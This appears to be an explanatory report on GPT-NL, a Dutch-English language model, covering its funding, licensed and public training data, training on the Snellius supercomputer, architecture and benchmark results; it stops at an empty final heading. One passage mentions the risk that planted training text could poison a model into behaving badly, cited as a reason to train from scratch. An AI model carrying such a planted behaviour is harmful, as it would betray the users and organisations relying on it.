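# GPT-NL: its training on Snellius, its test results and its release timetable

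## What is GPT-NL, and why was it trained from scratch?

GPT-NL is a large language model for Dutch and English, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Three non-profit Dutch organisations have been building it since November 2023, and a few organisations have been testing a beta version since February 2026. TNO, the national organisation for applied scientific research, leads the work and negotiates with the owners of text. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, runs the national supercomputer, Snellius, and designed the training software with TNO. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) is both a partner and a prospective user. It has terabytes of evidence to sort and is testing whether a version of GPT-NL tuned on forensic text does this better than its current models.

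Barbereau and Dom (2024), two TNO researchers, see the project as an answer to the dominance of ChatGPT. The launch announcement, TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), gave the purpose as digital sovereignty, meaning not having to rely on foreign companies for the technology. The Ministry of Economic Affairs provided 13.5 million euros through its agency RVO, according to the project page, TNO's *GPT-NL*. The project's second progress report, TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), describes a small team of about 25 people across several organisations.

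*System Architecture Document Training Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) lists three tasks for GPT-NL: summarising, simplifying, and answering questions from documents supplied with the question. Its makers do not intend it as a general chatbot. The third task is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the facts come from the documents and the model only has to read them and put them into words.

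GPT-NL reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It has about 26 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. During pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token of a text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts its parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

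A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but cannot yet follow a request. In an example from TNO's slide deck *GPT-NL* (2026), such a model is asked when *The Godfather* first came out. It writes 1972, then 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on, because a list of years is a plausible continuation of the text. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on selected examples. Examples of requests with good answers teach the model to give the year and stop.

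### Two routes to a Dutch model

A developer who wants a Dutch model can download the published parameters of a foreign model and continue training it on Dutch text, or start from random parameters and do all of the pre-training.

Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. GEITje, a Dutch model that Edwin Rijgersberg made as a hobby project, started from Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *GEITje-7B-chat*, it needed only 10 billion further tokens of Dutch text. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model of the same name, made by further training phi-2, a small and mainly English model, on 28 billion Dutch tokens. GPT-NL processed nearly two trillion tokens in pre-training. Computing needs grow roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so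 GPT-NL took about 700 times as much computing as GEITje.

Lensink (2024), in *De waarde van een Nederlands taalmodel*, gave the project's early reasons: existing models had seen little or no Dutch, did not sufficiently safeguard European values, made the Netherlands dependent on foreign multinationals, and raised privacy and intellectual property problems. The shortage of Dutch is a reason to build a Dutch model but hardly a reason to train one from scratch, since GEITje and *Fietje* also address it by building on existing models. The main argument for training from scratch is control over the training data. Once a model has been trained on a text, nobody can simply find that text in its parameters and remove it. Anyone who builds on a foreign model therefore inherits the effects of its training data, and TNO says it wanted to avoid data with unclear origins, copyright risks and personal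 data.

The OSAI Index, which rates models on openness, found no documentation of Mistral 7B's pre-training data, and Rijgersberg called that data completely unknown in *llama's en geitjes*, a talk about his own model. Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, raised the further risk of deliberate poisoning in a talk reported in IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). Someone may plant text in a training set to make a model behave badly. Training from scratch removes the risk of inheriting such behaviour from another model's weights, though the team's own data still needs checking.

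In January 2025, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN forced Rijgersberg to take GEITje offline, and he deleted the weights (Apostol, 2025, *LLM Taken Down in Netherlands Due to Training on Copyrighted Materials*). BREIN objected that the training text included tens of thousands of Dutch books from Library Genesis, an illegal online library, as well as articles copied from news sites. The defence was that the law allows text and data mining for scientific purposes. BREIN answered that the model was available for commercial use and that the scientific exception requires lawful access to the material. A week later, BREIN had a second Dutch adaptation of Mistral 7B removed.

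The episode supports TNO's case less directly than it may seem, because BREIN complained about the Dutch text that Rijgersberg had added, not about Mistral's own data. A clean Dutch collection would have met that complaint whether TNO trained from scratch or built on an existing model. But it would not have revealed what was in Mistral 7B, and TNO did not want that uncertainty in a model meant for ministries and police files. Rijgersberg, who had adapted Mistral 7B, also led the NFI's part of GPT-NL until September 2025.

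The drawback is a weaker model. Selmar Smit of TNO, one of the founders, said in an interview with Vels (2025), in *Founder GPT-NL*, that the team was aiming for roughly the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, and was "a few years behind". Computing power limited the model's size. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues thought about 7 billion parameters too few for the intended tasks and 70 billion too many for the machines they had, so they settled on 26 billion. The team also had less training data because it allowed itself to use only a small part of the Dutch text on the web. One EU-funded web collection alone has over 150 billion Dutch tokens, compared with about 61 billion for GPT-NL.

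Training from scratch did not require that second limit, however. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller points to Apertus, a Swiss public model whose makers used web text but removed material that rightholders had opted out. He argues that European copyright law permits this, so leaving such text out of GPT-NL was a policy choice. I think he is right that training from scratch and leaving out this text were separate decisions, and that TNO's publicity tends to present them as one.

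### What "from scratch" covers

The team began pre-training GPT-NL from random parameter values and built a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. They trained the tokenizer on 120 gigabytes of text, which took 64 hours, and gave it a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A tokenizer made mainly for English tends to split Dutch words into many small pieces, so Dutch text takes more tokens and is slower and more expensive to process.

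GPT-NL's architecture, meaning the plan of its calculation (how many layers it has, how they connect and which functions they apply), follows a published foreign design. It is unclear which one, because de Oliveira Filho and colleagues name Google's Gemma 3 in one chapter and Meta's Llama 3 in another. Llama 3 is very probably right, since the chapter that names it also gives the reasons for choosing it, and TNO's slides of March 2026 name it too. The training code builds on OLMo, an open American model. None of this brings in anyone else's training data, because an architecture contains no learned parameters, so it doesn't weaken the provenance argument.

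The synthetic text is a harder case.

Other models generated part of GPT-NL's Dutch training data, as van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. For one collection, scripts turned entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, into stiff Dutch sentences, which Microsoft's Phi-4 then rephrased. This produced 1.3 billion tokens. For another, MADLAD-400 translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch, which produced 6.2 billion tokens. The two collections make up about a fifth of the public Dutch text and about an eighth of all the Dutch training data.

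The team allowed models to convert text or data from a lawful source, but not to write new text on a topic from memory. The facts in the Wikidata collection therefore come from Wikidata, and the risk of leakage from Phi-4 is low, though not zero. The wording still comes from models whose training data the GPT-NL team did not select. Both models have permissive licences, but so does Mistral 7B, and its licence was not enough to settle where the data came from. The claim therefore holds without qualification for the weights. IO+ reports a broader claim, that the team could trace and justify every piece of data, which needs an exception for this model-generated Dutch.

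### The data

GPT-NL's training text consists of a public corpus, which anyone can download, and a smaller licensed part, which the team only describes. The counts below, from van Oort and colleagues, exclude any repetition of scarce text during training.

| Text | Billion tokens | Available to others |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 232 | Yes |
| English | 207 | Yes |
| German and Danish | 48 | Yes |
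| Dutch, public | 36 | Yes |
| Dutch, licensed | about 25 | No |

Dutch thus makes up about 11% of the training data, although the 2024 plan was for a model that was half Dutch and half English. The team added German and Danish because some research finds that related languages improve a model's performance in a language with little text. It added code because that may improve reasoning as well as programming.

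Documents from municipal councils make up 14.1 billion of the 36 billion tokens in the public Dutch part, and government announcements, court rulings, parliamentary papers and old archives supply much of the rest. This mix results from the team's licence rules. It is legally unsettled whether a language model counts as a derivative work of the texts it was trained on, and the team assumed that it might. On that assumption, they had to exclude texts whose licences forbid derivatives or commercial use. A "share-alike" licence could also oblige TNO to release the model on the same terms, so they left out Wikipedia. In Open Future's analysis, Keller argues that this worry is almost certainly unfounded because share-alike terms do not extend to a model's weights.

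The team was even stricter with ordinary web pages. It searched seven web crawls for pages with a Creative Commons licence and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens. It then kept only pages whose licence was suitable and appeared where it plausibly covered the whole site, and checked the largest sites by hand. This left 37 million words.

A corpus like this contains little about the recent world, and news archives were the obvious way to fill that gap. On 17 July 2025, a month after training had begun, TNO announced an agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of private news publishers. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) reports that the agreement covers more than 30 national and regional titles, plus the news agency ANP, and over 20 billion tokens. The publishers received no money up front. Under the published terms, the contributors of licensed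 text together get half of the net licence revenue, so their earnings depend on whether GPT-NL attracts paying users. They also have a say through a Content Board, and TNO agreed to measures against technical extraction of their articles from the model.

Before training, the team anonymised or removed details that identify people who are not public figures, partly with a commercial tool called PrivateAI, according to *System Architecture Document Data Curation Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025). The evidence that this worked is weaker than the publicity suggests. Van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents by hand and found no personal data that the software had missed, only some harmless text that it had replaced by mistake. They admit that the sample is small; finding no misses in 100 documents is still compatible with misses in about 3% of all documents. De Oliveira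 Filho and colleagues also mention, in the training document, that detection of personal data might not have run on every dataset.

TNO first planned to let data providers, such as publishers, join and leave at any time. It gave this up as unrealistic because each departure would mean retraining the model and getting every user to switch to the new version. Now, when a provider leaves, either TNO takes measures to keep the provider's content out of the model's output, or the provider keeps receiving payment until a new version of the model appears. In both cases, the provider's text still influences the current weights. The progress report says that the team wanted to avoid a "Hotel California" feeling, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave, and has managed this only in part for the current version. TNO is releasing the weights under a controlled licence partly so that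 it knows who is using the model and can tell them about such a change.

### The objection about money

At the start, the team often heard that the project was impossible on this budget. The team says in its progress report that people no longer say so, because they have come to see that the aim was never to compete on scale but to build something that did not yet exist. This is a fair answer to the literal objection, since the team did pre-train a model of 26 billion parameters on lawfully acquired text. But it works partly by setting a lower target, and it does not refute someone who meant that 13.5 million euros could not buy a competitive model. Lensink says in the same report that many people realised only late that a first version does not finish the job, and that the work is capital-intensive and needs a long commitment.

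## How was the model trained on Snellius?

Snellius, SURF's supercomputer in Amsterdam, consists mostly of ordinary processors. VU Amsterdam's *Snellius*, a guide for researchers, recommends it for large simulations and models. Training a language model takes graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Utrecht University's *HPC and Cloud Facilities at SURF* lists over 1,200 nodes (separate computers linked by a fast network) with ordinary processors, 72 with four Nvidia A100 GPUs each, and 88 with four of the newer H100s each. Lenovo built the H100 part, which dates from 2024, according to TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

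The GPT-NL team pre-trained its model on 22 of Snellius's H100 nodes, which have 88 GPUs in total, a quarter of the machine's H100s. The job script, the table of settings and the appendix on scaling all give 22 nodes. In their document on the training, de Oliveira Filho and colleagues also write "220" in one passage and "202" in another, but both must be slips, since Snellius has only 88 H100 nodes. *Infrastructure for AI* (Aaij, 2026) gives a matching total of 352 H100s, at four per node.

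GPT-NL's 26 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Training also requires, for each parameter, a gradient, which shows which way to adjust it, and two running averages of past gradients. Together these exceed the 94 gigabytes of memory on one of Snellius's H100 GPUs. The team therefore used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a small part of all these numbers, fetches the rest when it needs them, and works on its own share of the text. This requires the GPUs to exchange data constantly. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues tested the method with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on 1 to 22 nodes. They call the loss of speed minimal and credit the fast network, but they publish the results only as graphs.

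### A run made of five-day jobs

Each job on Snellius could last at most five days, so the team trained the model in a long chain of jobs. Sixty seconds before the limit, the scheduler, the program that shares out the machine, sent a stop signal, and the next job continued from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training state. The team saved a permanent checkpoint every 880 steps and a temporary one every 110 steps (an appendix gives 220). At the run's average speed, 110 steps took about three hours, so a crash lost at most that much work. Because 110 is divisible by 22, 11, 10, 5 and 2, the run could also resume on any of those numbers of nodes without repeating text.

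The training had to be flexible because other researchers also use Snellius, SURF has to maintain it, and nodes break down. The team reserved up to 22 nodes for its exclusive use and sometimes continued with fewer. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues say that maintenance and shared use made the training intermittent and longer, but they don't say how many days were lost.

### Why 26 billion parameters?

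With 7 and 70 billion parameters rejected, the model's size had to fall somewhere in between. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many earlier training runs, predict the best model size for a given amount of computing, and they gave about 40 billion. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues went lower for two main reasons. The laws cover only the computing used in training, but a smaller model also needs less computing each time someone uses it. Meta had also found that its Llama 3 models kept improving when trained on far more text than the amount the laws predict is best.

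The second reason is weaker for GPT-NL than for Meta, which had much more fresh text. GPT-NL had 549 billion unique tokens and was trained on many of them several times. But the shortage of text is also an argument against a bigger model. The usual rule of thumb from these scaling laws is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-NL's collection provides 21 at 26 billion parameters, and would have provided only 14 at 40 billion.

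The model has exactly 26,034,640,896 parameters. It has 48 layers and a width of 6,144, meaning that it represents each token internally with 6,144 numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has 32 heads that share 16 sets of keys and values, which halves the memory needed to store keys and values while the model generates text. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues do not state the width of the feed-forward part, but a width of 21,504 gives exactly their total parameter count.

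| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 128,000 × 6,144 | 786,432,000 |
| Attention | 48 × (2 × 6,144 × 6,144 + 2 × 6,144 × 3,072) | 5,435,817,984 |
| Feed-forward | 48 × 3 × 6,144 × 21,504 | 19,025,362,944 |
| Normalisation | 97 × 6,144 | 595,968 |
| Output embedding | 128,000 × 6,144 | 786,432,000 |
| Total | | 26,034,640,896 |

The parameter count adds up only if the model has two separate embedding matrices, one for reading tokens in and one for predicting the next token. Llama 3 has two at this scale, while Gemma 3 uses a single matrix for both. The feed-forward width is also 3.5 times the model's width, as in the Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. So the arithmetic supports the chapter that names Llama 3 as the design, not the one that names Gemma 3. The published count of "non-embedding" parameters, 25,248,208,896, contains a small error, because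 it leaves out only one of these matrices although it is described as leaving out both.

The vocabulary of 128,000 tokens was a compromise as well. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so common Dutch words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. The tokenizer of Salamandra, a multilingual model from Barcelona, was competitive in a comparison of tokens per Dutch word, but it has a vocabulary of 256,000, which would have added about 1.6 billion parameters to GPT-NL.

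### Three epochs and an annealing phase

An epoch here is one pass over a prepared mixture, in which some texts occur several times. For the three main epochs the team aimed for 50% English, 25% Dutch, 15% code and 10% other languages. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues give these amounts, in billions of tokens:

| Phase | Dutch | English | Code | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
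| Epoch 1 | 139.89 | 279.78 | 83.93 | 55.96 | 559.56 |
| Epoch 2 | 116.74 | 269.10 | 80.73 | 53.82 | 520.40 |
| Epoch 3 | 116.74 | 269.10 | 80.73 | 53.82 | 520.40 |
| Annealing | 73.20 | 266.24 | 31.71 | 7.93 | 379.07 |

When training began in June 2025, the team had only 21.1 billion Dutch tokens, about 6% of its text. It set aside 2% of these to check the model's progress and put the other 20.7 billion into the mixture 6.75 times, which gives the 139.9 billion in the table. Each epoch therefore included the average Dutch document almost seven times and the average English one 1.4 times.

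During epoch 1 the Dutch collection grew from 21 to 61 billion tokens, mainly because the newspaper archive arrived, along with the translated YouTube transcripts and other late material. Together, these additions tripled the amount of high-quality Dutch text, from 14.9 to 46.2 billion tokens. IO+ had reported that the newspapers would probably double it. From epoch 2 onwards the team used the older Dutch text once per epoch and the new text 2.74 times. Over all three epochs, the rates add up to nearly nine passes through the older text and about five and a half through the new text.

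The Dutch share of the mixture fell slightly, to 22%, but it now contained far more distinct text. This was a good trade, because a model learns less from each repetition of a text and becomes more likely to memorise passages word for word. Memorisation is a sensitive matter for newspaper articles whose publishers want protection against extraction.

The supply of code grew even more, from 86 to 232 billion tokens, after the team adjusted its filters. This was more code than the team wanted, and each later epoch used only about a third of it.

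Van Oort and colleagues write that the team would generally repeat datasets less if they had a high risk of harming the model's output. The published rates do not show this, as Dutch text labelled low or medium quality had the same 6.75 repetitions in epoch 1 as text labelled high quality. Quality and risk are separate labels, so the team may still have repeated riskier datasets less within a group, but it did not generally repeat better text more in the main epochs.

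That bias came in the annealing phase. Until then the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the parameters, had stayed constant after a short warm-up. Many developers lower it gradually on a schedule that requires fixing the length of the run in advance. A constant rate let the GPT-NL team add text and extend the run midway, which suited a machine with unpredictable interruptions. During annealing the rate fell to about a third of its earlier value while the model trained mostly on good text. Staff had labelled whole datasets by hand for this purpose, rating council documents and newspapers as high quality, ordinary web pages as medium, and badly scanned archives and automatic transcripts as low.

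The team first annealed a copy of the model after epoch 2, to have a usable version early, while epoch 3 ran in parallel. It then annealed the result of epoch 3. Both times the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, fell faster than before. It rose on low-quality text, as the team had intended. The loss had jumped when the mixture changed between epochs 1 and 2, and it spiked occasionally, but the run recovered without intervention.

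### How many tokens, and until when?

The table adds up to 1.98 trillion tokens. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues give 1.9 trillion in their text, and TNO's slide deck *GPT-NL* gives about 1.8 trillion. The annealing row is the most likely source of the difference.

At each step, the 88 GPUs together processed about 13 million tokens. Each GPU processed three rounds of 12 sequences, and each sequence was 4,096 tokens long. One table lists 8 sequences per round, but the scaling appendix and the name of a checkpoint folder both have 12. The settings list 12,448 annealing steps, which at 13 million tokens per step comes to 162 billion tokens, not 379 billion.

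The language shares support the same conclusion. The plan for annealing was 35% Dutch, 40% English, 20% code and 5% other languages. The table's amounts for code and other languages match those shares if the total is about 159 billion tokens, close to the 162 billion from the step count. The 266 billion English tokens do not fit, because they would make English 70% of the mixture. Another table gives annealing the same mixture as epoch 2, including low-quality text, which contradicts both the plan and the loss curves.

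The best estimate is therefore that the annealing phase used about 160 billion tokens, bringing the total to about 1.76 trillion. This agrees with the slides. But 162 billion is also 15% of the first two epochs together, so the step count may belong to the earlier annealing of the epoch 2 copy.

The sources also disagree about when training ended. It began on 16 June 2025. The slides give 15 December as the end date, while De Oliveira Filho and colleagues give 31 December in a document dated 22 December. The earlier date is more plausible because the document's cover date is before 31 December, but the document also has a 2026 copyright line, so someone may have edited it after its cover date.

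### How much of the machine's capacity did the run use?

Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-NL, with 26.03 billion parameters and 1.98 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. With 1.76 trillion tokens, it gives about 2.7 × 10²³.

Nvidia rates this version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, 88 of them running without a break from 16 June to 31 December could have done about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On average, the run used about a fifth of the peak capacity (18 to 23%, depending on which token count and end date are right) and processed roughly 1,300 tokens per second on each GPU.

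GPUs cannot reach their rated peak in practice because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other, so the low figure does not mean that they stood idle four fifths of the time. To save memory, the team also had them discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which adds about a third to the work. The formula counts neither this recomputation nor the extra annealing after epoch 2. According to the slides, an epoch covered about 540 billion tokens and took 1.5 months, which works out at a quarter of the peak. TNO's figures do not show how much of the remainder was due to GPUs running slowly and how much to GPUs standing idle.

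The energy use is even less certain. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues explain in the document on data curation that the measuring software sometimes made the job scheduler unstable, so the team switched it off for some long runs. The team planned to estimate the total from shorter runs and publish it separately. TOP500 lists a power use of 296 kilowatts for the whole H100 part of Snellius under a heavy test load. A quarter of that, day and night until 31 December, would be very roughly 350 megawatt-hours. Stoppages would lower this figure, and cooling would raise it.

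### Longer inputs

During pre-training GPT-NL handled 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words. This is little for a model that is supposed to summarise reports and answer questions from several documents. The context length is hard to increase afterwards because the model keeps track of word order by rotating the numbers that represent a token by an angle that depends on the token's position. Texts longer than 4,096 tokens produce angles that did not occur in training. Developers can rescale the rotations so that longer texts stay closer to the familiar range, or train the model further on longer texts, usually in stages, so that it learns to connect passages that lie far apart.

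De Oliveira Filho and colleagues applied the rescaling and tested the epoch 2 version on inputs of up to 16,384 tokens. They also prepared sets of texts of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens for the further training, but they do not report how much of this training took place. TNO still gave the context length as 4,096 tokens in its slides of March 2026.

### Instruction fine-tuning

Between July and December 2025, the team also worked on instruction fine-tuning, mostly with the annealed epoch 2 version because the final one did not exist yet. In this stage, the program computes the loss only over the answers in the examples, so the model learns to respond to requests rather than write them. According to the slides, one pass over about 170 million tokens took 12 hours on 32 GPUs. This is a tiny fraction of the computing used for pre-training.

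Finding suitable examples was harder. TNO commissioned a Dutch set of about 15,000 requests and answers from one company's annotators. According to the slides, the set had about 10,000, with a target of 15,000, and its examples of simplification, one of the model's three main tasks, were not good.

The team also bought a licence for Goeievraag.nl, a Dutch question-and-answer site. Another language model scored about 62,000 answers from the site for accuracy, helpfulness and other qualities, and the team kept 19,778. Open datasets supplied most of the rest, including mathematics problems, questions about scientific papers and volunteers' conversations. The total was 409,083 examples, of which at most 9% were Dutch. The model may therefore have learned to follow instructions largely from English.

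Rules on provenance limited the choice of data here as well. The team excluded open datasets that language models had written, and the parts of the FLAN collection with a share-alike or non-commercial licence. It then tried three methods of selecting the best remaining examples, but each gave a worse model than using them all. One method, a classifier with no training in Dutch, mostly threw out the Dutch examples. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues suspect that they had too little data to be selective.

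The GPT-NL team has for now left out two stages that usually follow this kind of fine-tuning, because it was short of data, computing power and time. In the first, preference tuning, a model learns from people's judgements about which answers are better, including which are safer and have the right tone. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics, and is rewarded for correct answers.

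The team also left safety objectives, such as not producing disinformation or harmful content, off its list of priorities for fine-tuning. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues call these objectives important, but they had no data for them and thought preference tuning might suit them better. At this stage, protection against harmful output therefore depended mainly on filtering the training data. But van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the team kept a lot of harmful content from the old archives for its historical value.

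## How well does GPT-NL perform?

In 2025, Smit was aiming for GPT-NL to perform at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. In September 2026, TNO again stressed that it was not a competitor to the largest international models. It was supposed to be strongest in specialised uses, for organisations that want control over their data. The most important measures are therefore how well it summarises, simplifies and answers questions from documents, with older models as a rough comparison.

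The best-known claim about GPT-NL's quality is that it already summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", as Lensink says in TNO's progress report of February 2026. No model has that name, so he could mean GPT-3, which dates from 2020, or GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT ran on when it appeared in late 2022. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) gives the model as GPT-3 and attributes the claim to Frank Brinkkemper, the project's R&D manager. Only outperforming GPT-3.5 would show that the team had reached Smit's target.

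Lensink outlines a method in which the team gives the model longer texts and compares its summaries with verified reference summaries, but she gives no scores for either model. The claim is plausible if she meant GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on far less text than GPT-NL, very little of it Dutch. But nobody outside the project can check it without GPT-3's scores on the same test.

### Tests during pre-training

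While the model was training, the team regularly gave it multiple-choice questions to catch faults early. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues used five sets:

- PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal.
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge consist of school science questions. The Challenge set contains those that simple word-matching programs got wrong.
- HellaSwag describes the start of an ordinary scene and asks which of four endings is the most plausible.
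- MMLU consists of exam questions, here from science and technology.

The first three sets were in English. The team used machine translations of HellaSwag and MMLU because they had no official Dutch versions.

| Test | Score from guessing | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.50 | about 0.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.25 | about 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.25 | about 0.4 |
| HellaSwag, Dutch | 0.25 | near or below 0.25 |
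| MMLU science, Dutch | 0.25 | near or below 0.25 |

For comparison, OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored about 0.83 on PIQA, 0.70 on ARC-Easy and 0.52 on ARC-Challenge. The test set-ups differ, so the small gap on PIQA means little, but the gaps of about 0.1 on the ARC science questions are more likely to reflect a real difference. GPT-NL's scores on these three English tests rose quickly in epoch 1 and then levelled off, so the later epochs improved them little.

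De Oliveira Filho and colleagues interpret the two Dutch results as a sign of weak reasoning. That is doubtful, because HellaSwag requires no multi-step reasoning and MMLU tests knowledge as much as reasoning.

### EuroEval

The team also ran EuroEval, a public set of benchmarks for European languages, on saved versions of the pre-trained model. EuroEval runs each test ten times on resampled data and averages the results. The prompt usually contains solved examples to show the model what to do, and the sentiment test uses 12.

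| Task | What the model has to do | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Decide whether a review is favourable | 58 | 90 |
| Named entities | List the people, places and organisations in a text | 38 | 36 |
| Linguistic acceptability | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical | 17 | 19 |
| Reading comprehension | Answer a question from a passage | 66 | 51 |
| Knowledge | Answer exam or citizenship questions | 10 | 2 |
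| Common sense | Choose the most plausible ending | 3 | -2 |
| Summarising | Summarise an article | 67 | 61 |

These numbers are not all percentages of correct answers, although de Oliveira Filho and colleagues write them with a percent sign. A percentage of correct answers cannot be negative. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, EuroEval uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how far the model's answers go together with the right ones. With two possible answers, the formula is:

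MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the grammar test, TP and TN are the numbers of good and bad sentences that the model labels correctly. FP is the number of bad sentences it labels as good, and FN is the number of good sentences it labels as bad. EuroEval multiplies the result by 100, so a perfect model scores 100, guessing scores about 0, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

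If a model judges 1,000 good and 1,000 bad sentences and gets 600 of each right, the coefficient is (600 × 600 − 400 × 400) / 1,000,000, or 0.20. GPT-NL's score of 19 for Dutch therefore corresponds to about 60% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a test with four options, a score of 2 corresponds to roughly 26 or 27% correct and a score of -2 to between 23 and 24%, if all four answers are about equally common. On the Dutch common-sense test, the model was therefore guessing rather than systematically choosing bad endings.

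The score of 90 for Dutch sentiment is very good, about 95% correct by the same conversion. The Dutch test consists of book reviews that are either positive or negative. The English test is harder because it also has a neutral category, so the scores don't show that GPT-NL is better at Dutch than at English.

Reading comprehension and summarising are closest to what GPT-NL is for. The reading comprehension score reflects how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and it is 15 points lower in Dutch than in English. Both tests derive from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The gap is an uncomfortable result for a model trained from scratch for Dutch, although awkward wording in the translated Dutch test may explain some of it.

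De Oliveira Filho and colleagues call GPT-NL's summarising scores acceptable. EuroEval usually measures this task with BERTScore, which compares the words in a summary with those in a reference summary by meaning. Even weak summaries score well above zero on it, so a score of 61 is hard to interpret without another model's score for comparison.

GPT-NL has no score for simplification, the remaining intended task. EuroEval had no test for it, and a separate group within the project was developing Dutch tests for simplification and bias.

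Brinkkemper says in the progress report that such benchmarks do not suit Dutch perfectly and that the team corrects for this, but does not explain how. Computer Weekly concluded that the model "performs respectably on standard benchmarks". That is true of sentiment and perhaps of summarising and English reading comprehension, but not of grammar, knowledge or common sense.

### Is the answer format to blame?

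De Oliveira Filho and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the multiple-choice format, which requires the model to answer with a letter. A model can assign a high probability to the right answer and still fail to match it to its letter, especially before fine-tuning.

The software used for the tests during pre-training has two formats. In one, the model picks a letter. In the other, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each answer and takes the most probable one. GPT-NL did reasonably well on PIQA and both ARC tests, which used the second format, but scored at chance on the Dutch MMLU test, which used letters. The letter format may well have hidden some of the model's knowledge.

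It can't explain the grammar scores, however, because the grammar test asks for the word "correct" or "incorrect", not a letter, according to the team's description of EuroEval. The sentiment test also asks for one of a few fixed words, and GPT-NL scored 90 on it in Dutch.

The Dutch HellaSwag result during pre-training is an even bigger problem for this explanation, because that test didn't use letters either. The program only had to compare the probabilities of four endings, which is very close to what the model learned to do in pre-training, and the model's loss on Dutch text kept falling. A score at chance throughout is so odd that a fault in the translated questions, or in the program that reads them, is at least as likely as a complete lack of common sense. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues do not discuss that possibility. Running the same test on another model that handles Dutch would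 quickly show whether the test is at fault.

### Long texts

RULER tests how well a model uses long inputs. In the simplest tasks, the model has to find one fact, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text. In the harder ones, it has to find several facts, count words or answer questions from passages. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues ran all 13 tasks on GPT-NL, with its positions rescaled for longer inputs, and on Meta's Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. They do not give the Llama model's size, but their comments suggest it is smaller than GPT-NL.

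GPT-NL averaged 0.80 at 4,096 tokens, 0.75 at 8,192 and 0.70 at 16,384. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.95, 0.94 and 0.92 at the same lengths. GPT-NL lost about 12% of its score when the input became four times as long, while Llama 3.1 lost less than 4%.

The separate tasks are more informative than the averages:

| Task | GPT-NL, 4,096 | GPT-NL, 16,384 | Llama 3.1, 4,096 | Llama 3.1, 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
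| Find one number | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find one long random code | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find several values for one name | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| List the most common words | 0.64 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Answer a question from passages | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Combine facts from several passages | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

GPT-NL finds a single number every time, even in inputs four times as long as those it was trained on. It fails much more often when it has to reproduce a long code exactly or collect every value that belongs to a name. This could matter because official files are full of reference numbers and of facts scattered over many pages.

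The tests in the last two rows are the closest to answering questions from documents. GPT-NL is far behind on them even at 4,096 tokens, its normal length, so the extension to longer inputs does not explain most of the gap. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues write that "our models perform bad" even at the normal length. They call the extended model's performance "very inferior to any SOTA models" (the best current ones) and say it is also worse than that of smaller models from a couple of years earlier.

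The RULER results are for the weights from epoch 2. The final model trained for one more epoch and may do better, but that epoch used the same input length and mixture of text, so there is no obvious reason to expect a large improvement. RULER's texts are in English, and results for Dutch could be better or worse.

### After instruction fine-tuning

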